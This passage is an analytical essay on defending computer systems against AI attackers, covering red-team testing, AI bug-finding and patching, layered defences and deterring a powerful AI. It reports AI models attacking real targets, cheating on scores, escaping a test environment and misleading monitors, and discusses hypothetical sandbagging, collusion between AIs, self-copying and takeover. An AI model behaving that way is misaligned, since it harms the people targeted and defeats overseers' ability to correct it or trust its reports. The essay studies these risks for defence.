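But designers can share only what they know. No document a computer maker had in 2005 would have warned testers about Rowhammer. Testers who know everything the designers know may also still not think of the attack that would succeed. The people who designed the seven image defences had complete inside knowledge and still overrated them.

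### Weakening the defence on purpose

When nobody can break the real defence, testers can attack weaker versions until they succeed. Cryptographers do this when they attack seven of AES's ten rounds. A company could do it by switching off some of its layers of security. If testers sometimes get through two of its four layers but never through three, the full network has a margin of two layers against those testers.

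Tests on weakened defences also show whether the testers are competent. If an attacker trying to fool an image classifier may change a picture without limit, they can replace it entirely, so the attack should always succeed. If it doesn't, Athalye and colleagues conclude that the attack needs improving. Similarly, if testers can't get into a network with all its protections off, their failure to get in with the protections on shows nothing about those protections.

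Another version of this check is to plant flaws. Suppose a company hides 20 flaws in its software and the testers find 15 of them, or 75%. If they also find 30 real flaws, there are probably about 40 in total, of which about 10 have not been found. This estimate is too low if the real flaws are harder to find than the planted ones, as they may well be. The company can only plant flaws that it can think of, so the method can't estimate how many flaws of an unknown class remain.

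A measured margin has the same limit, because one new idea can remove it, as HAWK's designers discovered. If an attacker finds a way around all four layers, the two spare ones give no protection.

### Plotting breaches against the strength of the tester

Defenders can run the same test with a series of stronger attackers and see how quickly the results get worse. AISI tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps over all its attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished (AppSec Adventures, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, 2026). A month later, a newer version of Mythos finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and also completed a second network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, *Anthropic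 Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026).

A defender who counted only completed attacks would have seen no breaches before Mythos. Tracking the average number of steps completed would have given an earlier warning, because Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway. Testers should therefore record how far each failed attempt got and what stopped it.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise curve. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap so much that the results on the first network alone don't show that the newer version is better. More attempts would narrow the ranges but cost more.

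More attempts wouldn't show what the curve does beyond the strongest tester. It might continue smoothly or jump from one model to the next, as it did with Zero Energy. If a defence is safe only because nobody has had a certain idea, every tester will score zero until one has it. A flat curve is better evidence when defenders can explain it, for instance if every attack fails at a step that requires someone to enter a locked building.

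### Testing with the strongest unreleased models

AI developers can test defences with models that outsiders don't have yet. If a new model breaks a defence, defenders may have months to repair it before criminals get an equally strong model. OpenAI recommends that organisations continuously attack their own live systems with AI agents, because those systems change constantly and any change can accidentally open a gap. Such testing would probably have found the open internet connections in Irregular's tests, since an agent only had to try them.

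For a strong enough model, however, this approach is circular. Testers need an enclosure that will hold the model, but they can't know whether it will hold until they have tested it against a model that strong. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased research prototype, which OpenAI was running with some safeguards off to measure its full ability. Testers can reduce the risk by having the previous model attack the enclosure before the new one goes in. The enclosure is then still untested against anything the new model can do that the previous one couldn't, which may be little if the models are similar, or a great deal if progress jumps.

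AISI now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and says that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". That is the right aim, but evaluators still have to predict what the model could do if it tested those boundaries.

### Testers that recognise the test or hold back

An AI may act differently if it thinks it is in a test. After its incidents, Anthropic built simulated copies of the situations its models had faced. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. But in these simulations the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about inferring what they would do on the real internet.

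A model's written statements about its situation are not conclusive either. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, but it later withdrew that claim as too strong. When researchers replayed Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model's actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. None of them had combined mixed evidence about whether the targets were real with a hacking task that had no permitted solution.

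A model's explanations can also mislead whoever checks the results. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated, with no real harm done.

Holding back effort would be a more direct problem for defenders who use an AI to test their systems. Suppose a misaligned model finds 40 flaws in a network and reports 38. The company repairs those 38 and feels safer, but the model still knows two ways in. Planted flaws would expose a model that holds back indiscriminately, but not one that recognises the planted flaws and reports them all. Comparing the model's findings with those of an unrelated model might reveal the two missing flaws, if the second model can find them and doesn't withhold them too.

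The 2026 incidents contain no clear example of a model deliberately hiding its ability. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents were trying to raise their scores by cheating, which would make a model look better at hacking than its honest work justified. A model can also hold back for innocent reasons, as Mythos did at first with AES.

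Test results look the same whether a model couldn't break a defence, didn't try, or hid its success. Defenders can rule out some of these explanations by giving the model a similar target that they know it can break. If it fails there too, they should disregard its failure to break the real defence.

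## Deciding whether to rely on AI defenders

Most of the comparisons so far have set a superintelligence against people with much weaker tools, but Buterin thinks defenders could have better ones. In *My response to AI 2027*, he objects that the takeover scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. He would rather people faced a superintelligent attacker with a "slightly less Wildly Superintelligent" AI on their own side.

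An AI defender is an AI system that finds flaws, repairs them or detects attacks. A good enough one would weaken two of the objection's premises, because it could think of attack classes that no person has thought of and respond at the attacker's speed.

Buterin supports this with the scenario's own forecasts. AI 2027 has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and by 2030 its strongest AI is covering prairies with factories and solar panels. He argues that the second-strongest AI in that world should be able to fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. This is a fair criticism of any scenario in which AI transforms everything except protection, but his argument also requires the second-strongest AI to be on our side.

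### Why software might end up favouring the defender

Buterin predicts that developers will find every flaw before release, assuming that powerful bug finders are openly available. He accepts that if only the attacker has one, it will find many flaws.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and each run of a bug finder has an 80% chance of detecting any given flaw. One run leaves about 200 flaws. Five runs leave an average of 0.3, so an attacker with the same tool would probably find nothing. But if the attacker's tool can detect ten flaws that the developer's tool never detects, those ten will remain however often the developer repeats the search.

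Buterin expects two kinds of flaw to survive even when developers have excellent tools. Some arise because people's intentions are complicated, which makes it hard to work out what a program should do. Others will remain in software that isn't critical to security, because developers will use these tools to add features instead of removing flaws. He thinks neither problem applies to stopping an attacker from taking over "the thing keeping us alive". That is plausible for a small controller with one job, but less so for a hospital, where an attacker might start with a flaw in unimportant software and work towards the machines that keep patients alive.

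Buterin admits that he is more optimistic than most computer security experts, but argues that if millions of superintelligent AIs couldn't write code without such flaws, superintelligence must be much less powerful than AI 2027 assumes. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a superintelligence could break everything but secure nothing. However, the millions of AIs in the scenario work for the attacker, so their ability to write secure code doesn't help anyone else.

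Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, reached a similar conclusion in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, July 2026). He thinks cybersecurity probably favours the defender in the long run, because much of today's insecurity comes from a lack of money and attention. Developers earn more from new features than from fixing flaws, and other people often bear the cost of a break-in. Hospitals and city halls can't afford staff to install every patch and watch their networks all night, but AI could make both jobs cheap.

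His example of what developers can achieve is TeX, a typesetting program by Donald Knuth. Knuth stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed bugs since, and the program is now nearly free of them. Few companies would accept such a freeze. Barak hopes companies won't need one once coding costs almost nothing, but they might instead write far more code, as Buterin expects where security isn't critical.

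Barak also acknowledges that attackers may adopt AI sooner than defenders, and that a much more intelligent player could predict its opponent's strategy and use moves the opponent doesn't know exist. He is less sure that defenders have the advantage in biology. Google's security business expects software to follow a similar path. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) writes that code will eventually be harder to exploit than ever, but that the transition creates a "critical window of risk".

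### Five conditions for relying on an AI defender

Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky and others answered Buterin in the online discussion that Kokotajlo opened. Their disagreement comes down to whether five things would be true when the attack came:

1. An aligned AI defender exists.
2. It is not too far behind the attacker.
3. People can verify its work.
4. It is in use before the attack.
5. It will not side with the attacker.

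All five can hold for one job and fail for another. For example, an AI defender might be good enough to repair a web browser but not to advise a president.

### Whether an aligned defender exists

Kokotajlo points out that in the ending of AI 2027 in which humanity dies, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, wrongly believes it has succeeded. Academics or small companies might discover how to align a human-level AI in 2028, but by then OpenBrain's AI would be far ahead and could obstruct them. OpenBrain's Chinese rival has raced just as hard, so its AI is misaligned too.

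Having more companies might not help much. Demski argued that even if there were thousands of leading AI companies instead of three to five, they would all train their systems with similar methods and data. A mistake that misaligned one system could then misalign the rest.

Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario, suggested that it matters more whether people can tell if an AI is aligned. A company with a loyal AI but no way to confirm its loyalty would have to either trust it blindly or leave it unused.

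An AI defender requires less trust when people can check its work. If it reports a flaw in a program and supplies a file that should trigger a crash, the developer can open the file and see whether the program crashes. A disloyal AI could hide other flaws, but it couldn't easily fake this one. An AI that decides which of a country's networks to disconnect during an attack requires much more trust, because nobody would have time to check its reasons.

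### How far behind the defender can be

Kokotajlo thinks that a six-month lead would probably be too large for defenders to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader while AI was rapidly improving itself. At least one of them would also need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to take more than three months, so a company that started three months behind would end up more than six months behind.

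The gap in ability depends on both the length of the lead in months and how fast AI is improving. At AISI's February doubling time of 4.7 months, a six-month lead amounts to a factor of about 2.4. If ability doubled every month, the same lead would amount to a factor of 64. A lag that is tolerable today could therefore become fatal, even if the companies stay the same number of months apart.

Tom Davidson, who researches how quickly AI might advance, replied that six months seems fine because a takeover would take years, as would building large physical defences. This is a good answer if the attacker needs factories or robots, because the defender's AI would reach the attacker's present ability while the attacker was still building. It is a weaker answer to an attack on software, which might take hours.

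The attacker could also use its lead to stop the defender from catching up. Kokotajlo imagines the leading AI arranging mergers or driving rival companies out of business with better products. Even secure networks might not be enough by then. He argues that France could still lose the war with an unhackable power grid if the AI controlled robot armies built by the American and Chinese economies.

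Buterin concludes that spreading AI technology widely becomes more important, because defence is unrealistic only when one actor gets very far ahead. Kokotajlo agrees that opposing open AI models on principle becomes riskier, and that building one dominant AI isn't the only option. But he thinks the priority must be to align the most powerful AIs at any given time. He notes that society protects people from murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible.

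### Whether people can verify its repairs

The largest public test of AI repair so far was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked for about six days without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real software. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Patches took an average of 45 minutes, and each task cost about $152.

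The systems also found flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. DARPA initially counted 18, and CyberScoop reports that the systems patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C. A later analysis, *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), counted 25 such flaws, of which the systems had patched 12.

These are impressive results for 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. But most of the planted flaws imitated past ones, so the competition is little evidence of how well AI would handle unfamiliar attacks. Reliability mattered as much as skill, as the winner gained much of its lead because some of its closest rivals' systems stopped working partway through.

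Zhang and colleagues also tested how far people can trust a patch that appears to work. They gave the competition's flaws to two simpler AI agents, along with an input that triggered each flaw. Automatic checks tested whether each patched program still compiled, no longer failed on that input and passed its usual tests. Two people then reviewed each patch that passed.

| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed every automatic check | Patch wrong on human review |
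|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, a general programming agent | 53 | 20 (38%) |
| A simple agent built for security repairs | 57 | 26 (46%) |

Some patches only hid the symptom. For example, an agent might stop an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions, without correcting the mistake that caused it. Other patches blocked one route to the flaw but left another open, or changed what the program did. After one patch, an image program stopped crashing but drew the wrong colours along the edges of pictures.

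Both agents used a model from early 2025, so current models probably make fewer of these mistakes. The time needed for human review is more likely to remain a problem. The AI models' work cost about $340 in total, while the review took two person-weeks. In the competition itself, the share of correct patches ranged from 23% to 100% across teams. The more accurate teams tended to test each patch against several triggering inputs, attack the patched program again or have an AI criticise the repair.

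Incomplete repairs are also a problem outside competitions. Markovic (2026) reports in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* that a growing share of security fixes later prove incomplete or can be bypassed. A bad fix can be worse than none if it draws attackers to the flaw while users think they are safe.

All of these were honest mistakes, but a misaligned AI could deliberately write a patch that passes review and leaves a way in. The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis doubts that formal verification would solve this problem against a superintelligence, even though a small checker can confirm a proof whoever wrote it. In the discussion with Kokotajlo, he argued that the superintelligence's tools could exploit bugs in the proof-checker, or lead people to misunderstand what a tool does.

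Ruthenis was writing about tools from a superintelligence that people already have reason to distrust. His argument applies less to a weaker defender that has shown no sign of disloyalty. People can also make the attack harder by running the proof through several independently written checkers, but that would not help if they had misunderstood the property the AI proved.

### Whether anyone would notice neglected defences

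An AI could also undermine defence by doing too little. Demski pointed out that in AI 2027 all the defensive technology would come from AI, and the best AIs would be allied with one another. These AIs could fail to produce technology that threatened their plans, or produce a poor version of it. Kokotajlo imagines OpenBrain and its AI publicly funding many protective projects but leaving out the ones that would stop a takeover.

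Davidson proposed a test in which the company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts thought of an excellent project that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and people could then train it not to.

Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the evidence meant. He compared the AI with OpenAI, which he thought should invest in ways to prevent its own leaders from gaining too much power. Outside experts could list their top ten ideas for this, and OpenAI might be pursuing none of them. Some people would conclude that the company had bad intentions, but others would see an ordinary difference in priorities.

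Lukas Finnveden, an AI safety researcher, thought the comparison depended on who was applying the pressure. A few charities can't make OpenAI change course, but the government and most of society together probably could. OpenBrain's staff would have similar power over their AI if they all wanted the defences and acted together. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he had imagined leaders who trusted the AI and only a few suspicious employees. Davidson thought a real company was unlikely to make the effort.

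Davidson's test takes little enough effort to be worth running, but it can only catch an AI that omits ideas human experts already have. If the best defence depends on an idea no person has had, the AI can leave it out without arousing suspicion.

### Whether repairs arrive in time

Yudkowsky objects that people don't usually build protection before harm occurs. As an example, he asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of psychosis brought on by AI, and why nobody had built it beforehand.

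Project Glasswing is a partial counterexample. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before others had a similar model. It later invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and in October it merged the project with another programme to create one with three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

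Defenders found flaws early, but repairing them took longer. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by late May the company had disclosed 530 serious flaws to open-source developers, who had patched 75 of them. Open-source programs are free for anyone to use and change, and volunteers maintain many of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly, because a patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the figures, calling it weird that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details.

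The table shows the position on 2 November for flaws of all severities in open-source software, according to Anthropic (2026).

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to developers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by developers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Developers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. More than 3,000 of the reports had gone to developers without outside review, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report the remaining flaws, and that a published patch may not yet be widely installed.

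VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. The security company counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 of them added since early September, when the number of findings rose by nearly 12,000. It also found 1,654 duplicates. Curl's developers had rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to them, and confirmed only six, all of low severity.

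Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, thinks this criticism is partly right and partly based on a misreading of the figures. The public figures cover only open-source software, and partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without telling anyone, so the total number of repairs could be much higher.

Companies seem to fix flaws faster when they own the code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Businesses using another Anthropic tool with a publicly available model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In October, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) reported on a company-run effort to repair open-source code as well. OpenAI, which supplied patches with the 948 Linux flaws it reported, says the kernel's developers are repairing them quickly.

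This pattern partly supports Buterin. A developer who runs a bug finder before release doesn't have to wait for an outsider's report or persuade users to install a patch. But most software people depend on is already in use, so its developers also have to fix flaws that have built up over years. AI has made flaws much easier to find but not equally easy to fix. Until that changes, better bug finders may help attackers sooner than they help defenders.

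### Which side the defender would take

An AI that finds flaws for a defender also finds ways to attack. According to the November figures, Anthropic's models had found thousands of flaws that nobody had yet patched. If a future model were misaligned and its owners had asked it to find flaws like these, it would have a large supply of zero-days.

Finnveden warned in the discussion with Kokotajlo that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Using a second AI to watch the first would then achieve nothing. Davidson asked why they would cooperate with one another instead of with people. If even one AI sided with humans, it could expose all the others.

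Davidson also thinks people could make an AI better offers than a second AI planning to seize power could. People can promise it money or rights through courts they intend to preserve, whereas the AI seeking power is already lying and breaking the law, so its partners have reason to doubt its promises. An AI that cared little about gaining more beyond a certain point might settle for a modest reward, which a few people could offer without everyone's agreement.

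Finnveden supports trying such deals but doesn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He thought it less than 50% likely that people would make a generous offer, even if one would work. People might also be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth when each accused the other. Davidson replied that some evidence would be easy to understand, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself out of its data centre. He acknowledged that a careful AI might avoid leaving such evidence, but doing so would rule out some of its plans. Ruthenis was more pessimistic, arguing that people could neither enforce a deal with a superintelligence nor check that it was keeping its side.

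We have some reason to trust current AI systems to watch one another. In a Windows on Theory essay, Barak calls their faults "bounded misalignment". A model may cheat at its task or misunderstand it, but it doesn't usually pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If that is right, a model and a second model checking it won't both abandon their instructions for the same hidden plan. The checker can also be at least as strong as the model it watches.

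Extra AI checkers are worth having if their mistakes are independent. If ten checkers each had a 30% chance of noticing a harmful action, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of them noticed it. But if all ten were secretly working with the attacker, they would report nothing.

The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test in July are a mixed example. They cooperated against their developer's wishes, but only to raise their scores on a shared task, which fits Barak's description. A better test would give one model a reason to cheat and a second model the job of catching it, let them communicate, and see whether the second still does its job. Developers would have to repeat this test for each new model because, as Barak accepts, secret, long-term scheming could still emerge as AI becomes more capable.

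The defender could also change sides if an attacker takes control of it. Barak suggests that protecting many different systems might come to depend partly on protecting one AI that they all share. This would make updates easier, but one successful attack on that AI could expose every system it protects. deSouza similarly warns companies that the AI they use for defence must not become another way in for attackers.

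### Personal assistants against manipulation

Buterin wants each person to have an AI defender against persuasion as well. It would run on their own device, be loyal to them and warn them about manipulation. *My response to AI 2027* gives an early example, Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. Such apps can check web addresses, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours. Because the AI would run locally, whoever controls a central service couldn't quietly change its advice.

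He recognises that getting everyone to use such an assistant would take too long if superintelligence came within a few years. It might be enough to protect the people who make the most important decisions, such as politicians, civil servants and some programmers. Many of those he has met already consult several AIs. Kokotajlo replied that in AI 2027 nobody could supply them with a trustworthy assistant nearly as capable as the persuader.

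Anthropic reports that Mythos helped a bank detect and prevent a fraud of this kind, in which a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to arrange a $1.5 million transfer. That is encouraging, but the bank had one of the world's best models, and the criminal was presumably not using anything better.

An assistant also has to read the attacker's messages, so the attacker can try to manipulate it, for instance with hidden instructions. Barak expects AI systems to become more resistant to this. He notes that people and AI systems tend to fail in different ways, so a person and an assistant together could be harder to fool than either alone.

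How capable the assistant must be depends on what it has to judge. A simple program can compare an account number with the bank's records and block a payment that doesn't match, without analysing how the scam works. It is much harder to judge an argument that people no longer need to defend themselves against AI, which is the kind of persuasion that worries Buterin most. There is no record to check that argument against, and an assistant much weaker than the persuader might accept it too.

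## Combining layers and choosing what to rely on

An AI assistant that misses some manipulation can still be useful if other defences catch what it misses. Defence in depth means protecting something with several layers, so that an attacker has to get past all of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends independent, overlapping layers for managing risks from AI, but says they are unlikely to be enough on their own.

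### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a network has five layers of defence and each stops 90% of the attacks that reach it. If the layers fail independently, 10% of attacks get past the first layer, 1% get past the first two, and 0.001% (1 in 100,000) get past all five.

A shared blind spot is a mistaken assumption that several layers depend on, so an attacker who discovers it can defeat them all. For example, all five layers might rely on the same list of staff accounts. An attacker who can add a name to the list then gets past every layer at once.

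Let *c* be the chance that the attacker exploits a shared blind spot, *p* the chance that any one layer fails otherwise, and *n* the number of layers. Then:

chance of getting through = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ

If *c* is 5%, the chance that all five layers fail is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001, or about 5%. As the table shows, adding more layers of the same kind would help little.

| Layers | No shared blind spot | *c* = 1% | *c* = 5% |
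|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% | 5.10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% | 5.00% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.00% | 5.00% |

A weak layer that doesn't share the blind spot adds more protection than a strong one that does. If the company added a sixth layer that ignored the staff list and stopped only half of all attacks, the 5% would fall to 2.5%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to methods for making AI safe. They think researchers should often prefer a less reliable method if it fails under different conditions from the others. They tentatively found that many of the seven methods they analysed could fail under the same conditions.

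Engineers have long had this problem with machinery. In the NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Harry Jones (2025) reports that about a tenth of failures typically have a cause that disables all the identical units together. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat describe the usual way to calculate the effect, the beta-factor model, which treats a fixed fraction of each unit's failures as common to all. If each unit fails 10% of the time and a tenth of those failures are common, the whole system fails at least 1% of the time, however many units it has.

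### Programs that fail together

Some engineers hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss it with one another.

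Six of the programs never failed in a million tests, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. People tended to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of the problem, whichever university they attended. Knight and Leveson didn't think the instructions were to blame.

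The experiment covered one small program, and some supporters of voting systems criticised it. But Ron, Baudry and Monperrus got a similar result in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), when they gave the same task to AI agents from several companies. The 48 programs that passed an initial check failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected. Many of the agents calculated the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

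Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single AI-written programs to 131 for groups of three. But much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173.

Using different AI models helps, but only partly. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs written by different models achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs failed independently, compared with less than 30% when the same model wrote all five. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) extends the concern to companies that use similar models to write, defend and test their software, because the model testing the software may overlook the same flaw as the model that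 wrote it.

### Choosing layers that differ

Designers can try to lower *c* by making layers differ. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) explain in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that keeping layers apart, for example with separate power supplies or separate teams, can at best make their failures independent. Designers can do better than independence if they know each layer's weaknesses and choose another layer that is strong in those areas.

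Suppose half of all attacks use stolen passwords and half use software flaws. One detector misses 1% of the password attacks and 19% of the software attacks, or 10% on average. If detectors fail independently within each kind of attack, adding a second one with the same strengths would leave about 1.8% of attacks undetected, while adding one with the opposite strengths would leave only 0.19%. The 0.19% is lower than the 1% expected if two such detectors failed independently across all attacks. An attacker who could choose the kind of attack would go undetected 3.6% of the time against the similar pair by using only software flaws, but the choice would not help against the opposite pair, which misses 0.19% of each kind.

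Running several variants of a program together protects only against kinds of attack that the designers know about. *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, by Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, describes systems that give every variant the same input. The designers choose the variants so that no single input can compromise all of them, but this guarantee covers only particular classes of attack, and a new class might defeat every variant.

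Diversity also has drawbacks. Five different products need more maintenance than five copies of one, and each has flaws of its own. If an attacker who takes over any one product can control the rest, each added product makes the system weaker.

### Why a superintelligence would look for shared blind spots

The chance *c* that an attacker finds a blind spot shared by all five layers depends on the attacker as well as the defence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the layers share a blind spot. If human attackers would have a 10% chance of finding it and a superintelligence would have a 90% chance, *c* is 5% for the humans and 45% for the superintelligence. Adding more layers of the same kind won't lower *c*.

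A capable attacker would have good reason to look for a flaw the layers share before trying to break each one. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find websites. Guessing a separate password for each server would take 13 times the effort of breaking into one, but exploiting a flaw common to all 13 would take hardly more effort than exploiting a flaw in one.

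*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) shows that layers work well against large numbers of attackers if both the attacks and the layers are independent. With 100,000 attempts against five layers that each stop 90% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Three more such layers would cut it to 0.1%.

An attacker that learns from its mistakes needs far fewer attempts. Lohn considers one that can always beat a layer again after beating it once. With a 10% chance of success per try, it fails an average of nine times at each layer, or 45 times across five layers. Each extra layer adds nine failures instead of multiplying the attempts by ten. If defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each failure, the attacker has about a 10% chance of getting through 45 unnoticed. With ten layers, the chance would be about 1%. But an attacker that can practise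 on its own copies of the layers may make most of its mistakes where nobody can see them.

Ordinary testing can't measure *c*. A company can test each layer separately and find that it stops 90% of attacks, but multiplying the layers' failure rates assumes that *c* is zero. Testing all the layers together reveals a shared blind spot only if the testers happen to exploit it.

Even measuring accidental failures can take too long. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of about 114 years to see one failure. Letting several programs vote doesn't avoid the problem, because testers would have to show that joint failures are just as rare.

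Defenders can still look for shared assumptions directly. They can list the accounts, suppliers, software and people that each layer relies on, and investigate anything that appears more than once. This should lower *c*, but they won't know how large it is.

### Limiting damage and recovering

Defenders can also plan for an attacker who gets in. A water company could install a pump too small to add a dangerous amount of chlorine. An attacker who controlled every computer could turn the pump up to full speed, but the water would still be safe to drink. However, operators couldn't use a larger dose in an emergency either.

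In July 2026, an attack on Alpena Township in Michigan cut off remote monitoring of its water and sewer systems, but both services kept running, according to DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (2026). Lyngaas (2026) reports in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that, in the wider campaign that summer, some utilities told people to boil their water and switched their equipment to manual operation.

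Recovery helps little if the attacker can return. Restoring last week's software also restores the flaw that let the attacker in, so the defenders have to find and fix it first. A patient attacker might also stay hidden until the company has deleted every clean backup. If the company keeps backups for 90 days and an intruder has been changing its files for 100, it no longer has a clean copy of them.

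Recovery also assumes that enough people survive and remain in charge. A city can rebuild its computers after a cyberattack, but nobody could restore a backup after an AI had killed everyone or taken permanent control. Defenders have to prevent those outcomes, or at least limit the harm enough for people to fight back.

### Deterring an AI that already has power

Defences could prevent some attacks by making their success uncertain. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin argues that defences don't have to guarantee a clean human victory, because a high chance that an attack would at least partly fail could discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking. He concedes that a full biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did.

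Suppose an AI values complete control of the world at 100, its present position at 80 and losing everything at 0. If it can keep its position by waiting, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 80%. Defences that would fail 75% of the time would therefore deter it.

This argument depends on conditions that Buterin doesn't spell out. The AI must have something to lose. An escaped AI with no money, allies or secure computers might value its present position at only 5, and would then attack at any chance of success above 5%. A partial failure must also be bad for the AI. An attack that killed half of humanity but left the AI in control might be acceptable to it.

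Deterrence also requires that the AI be able to wait. If it thinks its developer has a 90% chance of replacing it, waiting is worth only 8, so an 8% chance of success is enough to make attacking worthwhile. Deterrence can also wear off as the AI improves. An AI with a 60% chance of success today might wait until its chance passes 80%.

The AI must also judge its own odds well. If its true chance of success is 60% but it believes the chance is 90%, it will attack, and people may suffer terribly even if it fails. In the test incidents of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when researchers gave it clearer signs that its targets were real, which is not encouraging. With many AIs, the least careful one matters most. If 20 powerful AIs each had an independent 5% chance of misjudging their odds in this way, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

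A defence can't deter an AI that doesn't know about it. Defenders would have to reveal enough to make the AI doubt its chances, without telling it how to get past the defence.

These conditions are most plausible for an AI that is rich, secure and cautious. So deterrence is a reason to build imperfect defences, but a poor reason to let a misaligned AI become powerful.

### A decision table for a city water system

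Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026) write in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* that about 80% of American water systems lack basic security, and that hackers attacked systems in 12 states in the summer. They blame Iranian hackers, but the reporter David Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water systems*, describes groups with links to Iran only as suspects.

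The table gives rough judgements of how much each measure would help one city.

| Measure | Human attackers | Present AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong passwords and quick patches | High | Medium, since attacks may come before the patch | Low |
| Pump controllers off the internet | High | High | Medium, since staff and suppliers still have access |
| Several layers of different design | High | Medium to high, if different AI models check them | Unknown, because *c* is unknown |
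| Chlorine pumps too small to poison anyone | High | High | High, but only against this harm |
| Stored water, spare parts and staff who can run the pumps by hand | High | High | Medium, if the staff are safe and willing |
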